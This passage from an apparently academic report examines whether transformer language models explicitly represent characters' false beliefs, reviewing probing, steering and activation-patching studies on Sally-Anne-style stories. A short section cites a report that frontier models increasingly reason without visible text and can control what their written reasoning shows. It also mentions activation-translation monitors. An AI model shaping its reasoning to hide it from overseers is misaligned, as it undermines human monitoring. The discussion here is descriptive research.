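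Steiner's definition requires something that carries Sally's belief, but it sets no limit on how hard that carrier may be to read. An encrypted note in a locked drawer might qualify. An account of explicit belief attribution in a network therefore also needs Kirsh's criterion, which is how easily the information can be accessed.

### What a reader of limited power can extract

Neuroscientists use "explicit" in something like Kirsh's sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) write in *Use and usability* that neuroscientists often call information explicit if a brain could extract it in a single further stage of processing. In practice, they usually test whether a linear reader, which works like a linear probe, can extract it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the visual system must process them much further before a linear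 reader could extract the object's identity.

Whether information counts as explicit depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues point out that everyone's brain contains a sophisticated reader of their own retina. One could therefore say that a person's retina represents the identity of objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. In a transformer, linear readers are a good place to start because attention heads form their queries and keys from weighted sums of the residual stream, and the rest of the layer also begins with weighted sums. The next layer can therefore pick up any information that a linear reader can extract in its first operation.

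Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much information a limited reader can get. They start with a family *F* of prediction rules. Each rule *f* takes an observation *x*, or no observation at all (written ∅), and gives a probability for every possible value of the quantity *Y* that the reader wants to know. The family must also allow the reader to ignore the observation. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve or approach:

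*H_F*(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *F* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*).

A rule pays nothing if it gave the true value a probability of 1, one bit if it gave it ½, and more and more as the probability approaches 0. The usable information is the amount by which the observation lowers the uncertainty:

*I_F*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_F*(*Y* | ∅) − *H_F*(*Y* | *X*).

If *F* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information, the quantity in Yetman's first condition for representation. With a smaller family, the two quantities can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. A spy with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they carry as much ordinary information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. For someone who can only read English, the messages carry close to zero usable information, and decrypting them increases it. Processing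 a message can never increase the mutual information between the message and something else. Usable information therefore gives a numerical counterpart to Kirsh's idea that computation makes information explicit, because computation can increase the information that a given reader can use.

### Sally's belief and the linear reader

A small example shows how a network could contain everything that settles Sally's belief without yet making the belief itself readable. Let *s* be the place where Sally puts the marble, with 0 for the basket and 1 for the box. Let *m* be 1 if Anne moves the marble to the other container, and let *v* be 1 if Sally is there to see what happens. If Sally believes that the marble is where she last saw it, her belief *b* is

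*b* = *s* XOR (*m* AND *v*).

Here *m* AND *v* is 1 only if both are 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. So Sally's belief matches the starting place unless she saw the marble move. Suppose a network's activations carry *s*, *m* and *v* on three separate directions and contain nothing else about the story. The linear reader in the table outputs "box" whenever 2*s* + *m* + *v* is above 1.5.

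| *s* | *m* | *v* | Sally's belief | 2*s* + *m* + *v* | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | basket | 0 | basket |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | basket | 1 | basket |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | basket | 1 | basket |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | box | 2 | box |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | box | 2 | box |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | box | 3 | box |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | box | 3 | box |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | basket | 4 | box |

The reader is right in seven of the eight cases. It is wrong when Sally starts with the marble in the box and watches Anne move it to the basket.

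No linear reader can do better. Suppose one could, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, and that it outputs "box" when the weighted sum is above a threshold *c* and "basket" otherwise.  Getting the fourth and fifth rows right requires *w*₂ + *w*₃ > *c* and *w*₁ > *c*, which together give *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ > 2*c*. Getting the last row right requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ ≤ *c*. Both can hold only if *c* is negative. But every input in the first row is 0, so the correct answer there, "basket", requires *c* ≥ 0.

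The network can remove the difficulty with one more step of computation. Two simple units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, are enough:

*b* = *s* + max(0, *m* + *v* − 1) − 2 × max(0, *s* + *m* + *v* − 2).

If the network writes the result on a separate direction, a linear reader of that direction gets all eight cases right. This step adds no information about the story, but it makes Sally's belief explicit for a linear reader, as *s*, *m* and *v* each were already. Before the step, the belief was only derivable, as in program B.

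Xu and colleagues' measure gives the state before the step a harsher score. If the eight cases are equally common, Sally's belief is uncertain by one bit. Because *s*, *m* and *v* together determine the belief, the ordinary information is also one bit. A reader that turns its weighted sum into a probability by logistic regression does best by ignoring *m* and *v* and giving the starting place a probability of 75%. Its average penalty is 0.81 bits, which leaves only 0.19 bits of usable information. Because the measure penalises confident mistakes, it can favour a rule that picks the right container in six cases over one that picks it in seven but makes more confident predictions. Once the belief has its own direction, the usable information rises to one bit.

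In the table's two false-belief cases, where *m* is 1 and *v* is 0, Sally's belief matches the marble's starting place, so a probe that reads only *s* would get every false-belief story right. To distinguish her belief from the starting place, an experimenter needs stories in which Sally sees the move, including some that start with the marble in the box. If stories of this last kind made up one in a hundred, the linear reader in the table would score 99% on a network that had never computed Sally's belief.

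*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a more powerful probe may learn the task itself rather than just reveal structure already in the network. In this example, a probe with two units of its own could get all eight cases right by computing *b* from *s*, *m* and *v*, but then the probe itself would be inferring what Sally believes from what she saw.

A network trained on the board game Othello provides a similar example. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Li and colleagues could not reliably read the state of the board with linear probes, but non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes succeeded later, when Neel Nanda and colleagues used them to detect whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether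 it belongs to that player and whose turn it is. The network had made ownership explicit, but the first linear probes were trained to detect colour.

A linear reader could still miss information that a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations. At the time, no one had found a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carried a variable that affected the model's behaviour. A linear reader is therefore a sensible first choice, but if it fails, a later part of the network may still be able to read the information.

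### Constant time in a transformer

Kirsh wrote long before transformers existed, and the analysis from here on is this report's own. A transformer produces each word in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers is the same however long the story is. If time means the number of sequential steps, every pass takes the same time. Anything the model could work out in one pass would then meet Kirsh's time limit before the model had worked it out. Suppose a model with 48 layers has *s*, *m* and *v* on separate directions at layer 20 and writes Sally's belief at layer 30. The belief would already count as explicit at layer 20, because the model needs only ten more layers to get it, so this test would not distinguish storing a belief from deriving it.

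If every operation is counted instead, almost nothing the model has read would be explicit for it. An attention head compares its query with the key at every earlier position, so the total work in a pass grows with the length of the story. Even fetching the word "basket" from the first sentence would fail the test.

Kirsh's scale of computation works better here than his time limit, and layers are a natural unit for it. From any given layer, we can count how many more layers the model runs before a linear reader can extract Sally's belief. If the count is zero, the belief is explicit for the next layer. In the example above, the count is ten at layer 20 and zero at layer 30. The count at layer 20 could have been as low as one, even if *s*, *m* and *v* had been at three different words, because a layer's attention heads can bring all three to one position before the rest of the layer combines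 them.

Existing tools would be enough for these measurements. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information about the context through the layers of several language models, and researchers could do the same for a character's belief. However, the layer count only records where a model made the belief readable, and the model might have been able to do so earlier. Layers also differ in size, so a distance of three layers in one model does not involve the same amount of computation as the same distance in another. As with any probe result, a direction that a linear reader can read may have no effect on the model's answer.

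For models that reason in writing, the number of words they need is another measure of how much computation they use. Each word takes a whole pass and the number of words has no fixed limit, so the constant-time test is somewhat informative again. Because models often write more than they have to, an experimenter could cap the length of the reasoning, find the lowest cap at which the model reliably names the right container, and check whether that cap rises as the story gains characters and moves. A model that needed no written reasoning for short or long stories would be getting the belief within a pass, while one that needed thirty words for a short story and three hundred for a long one would be working the belief out in the text.

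Once the model has written that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, every later pass can go back to that sentence. Kirsh noticed in 2010 that people use notes and diagrams in a similar way, to help them compute more explicit encodings of information they already have. The model still has to combine "Sally", "thinks" and "basket" at one position before a linear reader there can extract the belief, and this may take a few layers. Hadley was right that understanding a sentence takes more than one step, but if we measure explicitness by the number of layers needed, the sentence is still very close to explicit.

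## Belief content that can be read from activations or written reasoning

Two studies that first appeared in 2024 are the usual evidence that transformers explicitly represent other people's beliefs. Both trained linear probes to read a character's belief from activations, then changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed.

### Probes for what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used BigToM, a collection of short stories built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. The experimenters followed each version with a statement about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

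| Noor saw the swap | Statement | Statement is true | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

The experimenters gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story and the statement and recorded the output of every attention head at the last word. They then trained two probes on each head, one for the third column and one for the fourth. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probe for whether Noor believed it did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy on stories held back from training.

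That figure suggests that the best heads carried something closer to Noor's belief than the separate facts of whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement named. A probe that could read only one of these facts would score 50%. A linear probe that could read both on separate directions, and nothing else, could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Picking the best of Mistral's 1,024 heads inflates the score somewhat, though.

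However, the probe reads whether Noor would agree with a statement that the model has just seen. The activations could encode that agreement even if the model had no record of Noor's belief before it saw the statement. Programs A and B would both pass this test, because B could work out Noor's belief as soon as the statement appeared.

### Changing the activations

Zhu and colleagues next tried steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They added *α* × *σ* × *θ* at each chosen head, where *θ* is a direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the activations along it and *α* sets the strength. They tested Mistral and DeepSeek-7B on two-option questions about the character's belief. The last column below is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

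| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, four-way | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, character's belief | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| DeepSeek, four-way | 63% | 74% | 38% |

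The four-way direction came from another probe, which sorted activations into the four rows of the Noor table. The experimenters steered towards the last row, where the character believes a false statement. Steering along this direction also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on two other tasks, from 30% to 40% for predicting the character's action and from 22% to 38% for inferring a belief from an action. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this transfer as a sign that the represented beliefs help cause the model's behaviour.

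The results support a weaker claim. Steering along the direction for the character's belief, which is hard to explain without a belief variable, changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what was true may have masked its effect. The four-way direction did change the answers, but a four-way probe can work without a belief variable. Each row of the table has a different combination of values in the first two columns, so a linear classifier can sort all four rows perfectly using only "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement says almond". Steering towards the last row might only push the model towards "did not see" and "the original milk". This would raise scores on false-belief stories and lower them on true-belief stories, as happened in both models. In DeepSeek, the losses cancelled nearly all of the gain, and a random direction gave a slightly better combined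 score.

### Model size, tuning and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, reading the residual stream instead of single attention heads. Probes for the character's belief were inaccurate in early layers and more accurate from the middle layers on. Accuracy reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Tuning a model to follow instructions or hold conversations raised accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, but hardly at all in Llama-2-70B.

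Probes for whether the statement was true reached 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million weights, and they generally succeeded from the first layers. A model this small is unlikely to have tracked the story's events. In these pairs, the true statement always names the result of the change, so the probe could succeed by detecting how the statement's wording matches the story's.

The belief readings were also sensitive to wording. Accuracy fell when the experimenters put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It rose when they explicitly stated the character's initial belief in the story. Specifying that the statement was about the end of the story did not help, though they had expected it to.

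To steer the models, Bortoletto and colleagues subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right answers and averaged the difference over many stories. Adding the resulting vector raised Llama-2-13B-chat's combined score from 47% to 91%, and Llama-2-70B's from 78% to 95%. Because the vector is the same for every story, it cannot encode that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. It must instead improve the model's use of information from the story. The higher scores do not establish whether that information includes a belief attribution.

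Newer work has extended the method more than it has strengthened the conclusion. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same kind of linear probe to models that take in video, using simple scenes in a two-dimensional grid, and could read the main character's belief from many attention heads. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma-3-4B with a vector of Bortoletto's type and compared the steered and unsteered activations using probes for 45 mental activities, such as questioning and perceiving emotion. Accuracy on 1,000 BigToM scenarios rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, and the probe readings for emotional activities also rose. Chulo and Joshi attribute the improvement to emotional understanding. But the test compared the probabilities of one right and one wrong answer, so the steered model still did worse than chance, and the vector could have raised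 accuracy and the emotion readings separately.

Steering can also change much more than its target. Sahin and colleagues checked their own edits for this on prompts that contained no beliefs. The most likely next token stayed the same on 98.7% of these prompts when they added their vector and on 91.1% when they subtracted it.

### What a control task rules out

Control tasks test whether a probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Their control task gives each word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The network cannot have computed these labels, so any success on them is the probe's own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

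selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, whereas in the real task the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best probe for the control therefore memorises words, which is a different skill from the one the real task requires.

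Bortoletto and colleagues used a different control. They shuffled the belief labels at random among their examples, found that probes then scored at chance, and concluded that the original probes had not relied on spurious patterns. This does not follow, because when labels are random, no rule learned from some stories can work on others. Every probe will then score about 50% on unseen stories, including a probe whose original accuracy came entirely from a correlate of belief.

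A linear probe at one word position can derive little on its own, so the more serious worry here is that it reads a correlate of the belief. Decoders that combine several positions can derive more, so *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) tracks how many sentences each decoder can draw on. If an experimenter labels stories by whether Sally's belief is true or false, a probe may need to detect only whether she was in the room. Zhu's labels avoid that problem but leave others. The false-belief version of Noor's story says that she does *not* see the swap. If that "not" simply weakened the effect of the swap, the network would favour oat milk and so give the right verdict without representing anything about Noor. A better test would use stories in which one character sees the swap and another misses it, because the same statement would then need a different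 label for each of them.

A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the experimenters shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. An equivalent control in a study of belief would shuffle labels only among stories in which the same characters were present.

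A probe may correctly detect a distinction that plays no part in the model's answer. In one of the models that Steele and colleagues studied, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy, in layers 1 to 28, whether the word came from a clause about Anna's belief or one about reality. Yet the slice of activations that controlled the colour in the answer did not carry this distinction. A slice fitted to questions about belief changed answers about reality roughly 90% as strongly.

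### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what it would take for an inner state to count as one of a model's own beliefs about the world. They proposed four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: where the model should know the answer, the beliefs that a probe decodes should mostly be true.
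- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rewords the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Earlier probes had scored over 80% on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not". A probe could also be perfectly coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe rather than what the model believes. The uniformity criterion is partly for convenience, because researchers cannot do much with a state that needs a new decoding method for every topic. The use criterion is the hardest to test because nobody fully understands how a model turns its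 beliefs into text.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the standards to models' own beliefs. Large models did well on accuracy, though coherence was only moderate. Steering reliably changed their behaviour, and probes trained on varied data yielded directions that worked across subjects.

The standards need some changes to apply to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else. Accuracy has to mean agreement with what Sally believes, so the important stories are those in which her belief is false. Consistency is less of a requirement, because people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs and a model that attributes them may be right. The belief read from the model should still stay the same when the story is reworded. Uniformity should extend across characters, objects and kinds of story. To meet the standard of use, a change to the state that represents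 Sally's belief should change what the model predicts she will do, but not its answer about where the marble really is.

By these standards, the probe studies do best on accuracy. They do poorly on coherence, since ten random tokens were enough to disturb the reading. Zhu and colleagues found similar directions in all three of their tasks, which is some evidence of uniformity, though the stories for all three came from the same templates. The evidence for use is the weakest, since steering along the character's belief direction had almost no effect.

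### Whether the vehicles are distinct

Steiner's definition of explicit representation also requires the content to have a distinct vehicle, one that does not totally overlap with another. None of the four standards covers this requirement, but Bortoletto and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. Their probes kept most of their accuracy after they reduced each activation vector to the few directions along which activations varied most. The information about belief therefore occupies a small part of the available space, though other information may share that part.

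Recent findings on single neurons make total overlap look less likely in general. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in language models are understandable individually, contrary to the long-standing view that each mixes unrelated concepts. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Steiner's ban applies to vehicles that are active at the same moment, so a neuron that helps to carry Sally's belief in one story and a recipe in another would not break it.

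A model would have to build most belief attributions from parts that it also uses elsewhere, because there are far more possible combinations of believer, object and place than there are neurons. Each part could have its own vehicle without the whole attribution having one, so these results do not mean that some neuron stands for Sally's belief about the marble.

Tools that translate activations into sentences might show whether the parts occur together. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such translation is proving tractable and is the basis of monitors the company already runs, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. An experimenter could apply one to the activations just after Anne moves the marble, before any question or statement has prompted the model to consider what Sally believes.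 This would avoid the main weakness of Zhu's design. But a translator that can write fluent sentences can also infer Sally's belief from her absence, so the worry that a probe derives the belief itself applies even more strongly to a translator. One check would be to edit the activations to remove the supposed belief but keep the events of the story, and see whether the translator still reports the belief.

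### Written reasoning as a second vehicle

When a model reasons in writing, the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" easily meets Steiner's requirement, because no other sentence uses the same tokens at the same positions. It also meets Dennett's requirement, because the model can read it.

If the model writes "Sally did not see the move", the text explicitly states a fact about what she saw, as the third record in program B does. Her belief is only derivable until the model writes it down or computes it in its activations.

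Models use belief statements in their input. Steele and colleagues gave models a text that stated a belief, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", and added a clause about who saw what. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 kept the same answer about Anna in every case, and Mistral-7B did so in 95% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, the text described a later event that contradicted the stated belief. If the character saw the event, the model switched to the new colour in 91% of cases, but when the text then repeated the original statement, the model returned to the original colour every time. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' shortfall in reasoning about beliefs is also much smaller when they have a reliable written account of the story's events.

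The experimenter supplied the helpful text in these experiments. It is harder to establish whether a model depends on sentences that it wrote itself. In You and colleagues' study, a prompt to think step by step raised accuracy on one-character questions, but each extra word also gives the model another pass through its layers, so some of the gain could come from the added computation rather than the content of the sentences. The study that copied activations between runs supports this possibility, since a copied state was sometimes enough for a right answer without the written reasoning. A model's account of its reasons can also be wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options and say which attribute mattered most, and the stated attribute only partly matched the one that drove the choice. The choices did not involve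 theory of mind, but there is no evidence that models explain their answers to false-belief questions more reliably.

A direct test would be to stop a model after it writes "Sally did not see the move", change that sentence to "Sally saw the move", and let the model continue. If the answer changed from "basket" to "box", the model was relying on the sentence. If the answer stayed "basket", the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could have relied on the story, which still says that Sally was out of the room.

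The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. GPT-6 Sol answered most of You and colleagues' one-character questions correctly without extended reasoning, so if it attributed beliefs to the characters, it must have done so mostly in its activations. On four-layer questions about nested beliefs, however, extended reasoning tripled the models' mean score, which suggests that they could not do most of that work in the forward passes that produce a short answer.

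## Beliefs worked out when the question is asked

Program A records Sally's belief while it reads the story, and program B works it out when someone asks. To find out which one a transformer resembles, researchers have to trace what it computes at each word. A question that comes after the story cannot change the vectors the model has already computed for the story's words. On a single reading, a transformer that works like A therefore has to record Sally's belief at some word of the story, before anything indicates that a question about her will follow. *Trace as State* (2026) gets around this limit by giving a model a long text a second time, preceded by the model's earlier reasoning.

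Prakash and colleagues traced how the 80-layer Llama-3-70B gets from a story to an answer. Sahin and colleagues investigated what makes Qwen2.5-14B name the location where a character believes an object is, instead of its real location.

### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

In one of Prakash's stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. The prompt states that a character has a belief about a container only after filling it or being able to watch someone else fill it, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown". So Carla believes the cup contains coffee but has no belief about the bottle.

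Llama marks each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, an internal signal for whether the word is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer each get the first ID, and Carla, the cup and coffee each get the second. The ID does not depend on which name or drink the story uses.

The model uses these IDs in a process that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. One copy of an ID, the address, sits at an earlier word beside information that the model may need later, called the payload. Another copy, the pointer, goes to the later word where the model needs the payload. An attention head at that later word forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, so it retrieves the payload beside the matching address.

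Llama needs two lookbacks to say what Carla believes the cup contains:

1. Binding lookback: at the word "coffee", the model has stored the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, with "second drink" as the payload. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their IDs travel from there to the last position as pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and attention heads bring back "second drink".
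2. Answer lookback: "second drink" now acts as a pointer. It matches a copy of the same ID at "coffee", and attention heads bring back the drink itself.

### One story in Llama-3-70B

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching, and they repeated each patch at every layer. Every experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly.

The most informative patch produced an answer that was wrong for both stories in the pair. In the original story, Carla comes second and fills the cup with coffee. In the other story, she comes first and fills it with tea. The experimenters copied the vector at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. When they patched after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the vector already contained the drink. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed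 to "beer", which is Bob's drink and isn't connected with Carla in either story. The vector copied at those layers must have encoded something like "first drink", since beer is the first drink in the original story. The model therefore retrieves the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

The experimenters also used patching to test what the model stores at the drink words. They reversed the order of the two sentences about Bob and Carla without changing the wording. They then copied the vector at "beer" from the reordered story to "beer" in the original, and did the same for "coffee". Each word kept its meaning but received the IDs from its position in the reordered story. When they patched between layers 33 and 38, the answer about Carla's cup switched from "coffee" to "beer", so at those layers the drink words carry the IDs that link them to a character and a container.

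These IDs come from the names and containers earlier in the story. When the experimenters swapped the IDs there and let the model compute everything else as usual, the answer stayed the same, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When the experimenters also held the vectors at the drink words fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model gave the other drink. This worked between layers 20 and 34.

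*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other ways models retrieve items. The lexical mechanism finds the group of words that contains the queried one, such as "Carla". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer word itself, so it works only if that word is in the text. Neither could have produced "beer" in Prakash's patch. The lexical mechanism would have retrieved "coffee" from Carla's group, and a pointer made from "tea" has no target in a story without tea. Order evidently dominated in stories with two drinks, but the other mechanisms may matter more in longer stories.

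A more serious limitation is that none of these stories contains a false belief. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and it does. When a character lacks a true belief, the right answer is "unknown", so the model only has to check who filled what. BigToM, the collection that includes Noor and the oat milk, does contain false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same process there. In one pair, they copied the last position's vector from a story whose answer was "thrilling plot" into a story about two kinds of milk. Between layers 33 and 51, this switched the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first of the two in the story. Llama seems to use the same method in BigToM and the restaurant stories, but the directions that carried the ordering ID at the last position differed considerably between them.

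The experimenters also found both lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B and in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

### When one character can see the other

A second set of stories adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it. To answer correctly, the model now has to use who can observe whom as well as who filled the cup, as program B does.

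Prakash and colleagues took stories in which the character could not see the other one and patched in activations from stories in which they could. They checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink:

| Words patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer words | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

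Neither patch worked alone between layers 24 and 31. A lookback would explain this. By layer 24, the model has placed an address at the visibility sentences and a pointer at the question, so a patch that changes only one of them leaves them mismatched.

What this lookback retrieves is less clear. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched. The question about Bob would then also carry Carla's ID, which would match the address at "coffee". On this account, the model answers it by looking up what Carla did, and no record links Bob to coffee. But with only two characters, a payload that meant "Bob knows about the other drink too" would have the same effect. Stories with three characters could distinguish these explanations, but none of the three models solved them consistently when visibility mattered.

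Steele and colleagues found the same dependence on visibility in shorter texts. In each text, two people paint a cup different colours, an observer sees only one of them do it, and the model completes a sentence about what colour the observer thinks the cup is. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B changed their answers in about 99% of cases.

In both studies, the text describes who saw whom after the actions, so the vectors at the drink or colour words cannot contain that information. The question follows immediately, which leaves few words at which the model could update anyone's belief. In the Sally story, by contrast, Sally leaves before Anne moves the marble, so a model could mark her belief as out of date as soon as it reads about the move. Prakash's experiments show how Llama derives a belief late, but they give it little opportunity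 to do so earlier.

### A signal that a belief is out of date

Sahin and colleagues used stories in which the character can be wrong. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching true-belief version, she watches the truck move before she leaves. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck.

Two other tasks involve no beliefs but have the same structure, in that a representation or copy may have diverged from its source. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The other task uses lists in the programming language Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old contents when the program later changes `a`. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the change also appears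 in `b`. The question is what a particular item of `b` is now.

The experimenters built pairs of prompts and replaced the output of one attention head at the last position with its output from the other prompt. They measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two possible answers. To separate heads that respond to divergence from heads that respond to the answer, they used some pairs that differed in whether they involved divergence but had the same correct answer, and others that differed in the correct answer but not in divergence. The most important divergence heads were in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and the most important answer heads were in layers 36 to 46. When both properties differed, a head's effect had a correlation of 0.98 with the sum of its two separate effects, across all 1,920 heads.

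Largely the same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. With negative effects set to zero, the heads' effects in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their effects in the Python task and at 0.76 with those in the photograph task. Only 49 heads had a statistically significant effect in the belief task, so a small number of strong heads largely determine these correlations.

Steering is stronger evidence that the tasks share a signal. For 22 of the divergence heads, the experimenters calculated how the average output differed between prompts with and without divergence, separately for each task. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs while the model processed belief prompts, and measured the change in the gap between the scores of the wrong and right answers. These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities, and each extra point in the gap multiplies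 the odds by about 2.7. Compared with random directions of the same size, the shifts towards the wrong answer were:

- 20.9 logits for the direction from other people's beliefs
- 23.2 logits for the direction from photographs
- 15.6 logits for the direction from Python

Reversing the directions reversed the effects. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On Python prompts, for example, the belief direction had only 36% of the effect of the Python direction. The signals overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

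The stories always mention the out-of-date location first, so the signal could have meant "first location". The experimenters ruled this out with Python programs in which they could vary position separately. The divergence heads' outputs depended far more on whether the list was a copy than on where the item was. Patching these heads changed the answer even when the two programs had their answers at the same position.

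A further test used copied lists in which only some items were out of date. The heads tracked whether the question was about the copied list, but barely tracked whether the particular item had changed. If the signal works the same way for beliefs, it might mean that Sally's view of the world differs from reality somewhere, not that she is wrong about the marble. It might mean even less, because every copied list differed from the original in at least one item, so the heads could have been detecting only that there were two separate lists.

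### How the signal affects the answer

Sahin and colleagues next tested whether the signal controls where the later heads get the answer from. In false-belief stories, 26 answer heads gave an average of 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. The researchers took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, multiplied it by four, and subtracted it from the residual stream. The heads then attended more to the new location than the old one. Making the opposite change in true-belief stories increased attention to the old location.

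Accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2% on false-belief stories, but from 92.9% to 64.4% on true-belief stories. The model's preference between the two answers shifted in both cases, but usually not enough to change the answer when the belief was false. Restoring the answer heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. The signal therefore affects the answer partly by redirecting attention, but it must also act in other ways.

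Sahin and colleagues call the signal an abstract pointer because it seems to select the stored value or the current one without specifying a word position. But they acknowledge that two possible answers are too few to distinguish a pointer, which would pick out a particular stored value, from a bias that only makes the heads favour older information. With one old location and one new one, both would produce the same answer.

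Suppose instead that Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Ben last saw it on Juniper Lane, and it is now on Oak Street. Both beliefs are out of date, so a signal that means only "out of date" is not enough to choose between Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane. Sahin and colleagues propose testing such cases, with three or more possible answers or a separate stored value for each person.

The study's other limitations are narrower. It used three story templates, with one change per story and no beliefs about beliefs, and tested two models. It repeated the search for attention heads on the second model, Gemma-2-27B, but not the steering. Because the stories are so regular, a model could be using a very general template. Finding shared machinery also does not rule out additional machinery used only for beliefs.

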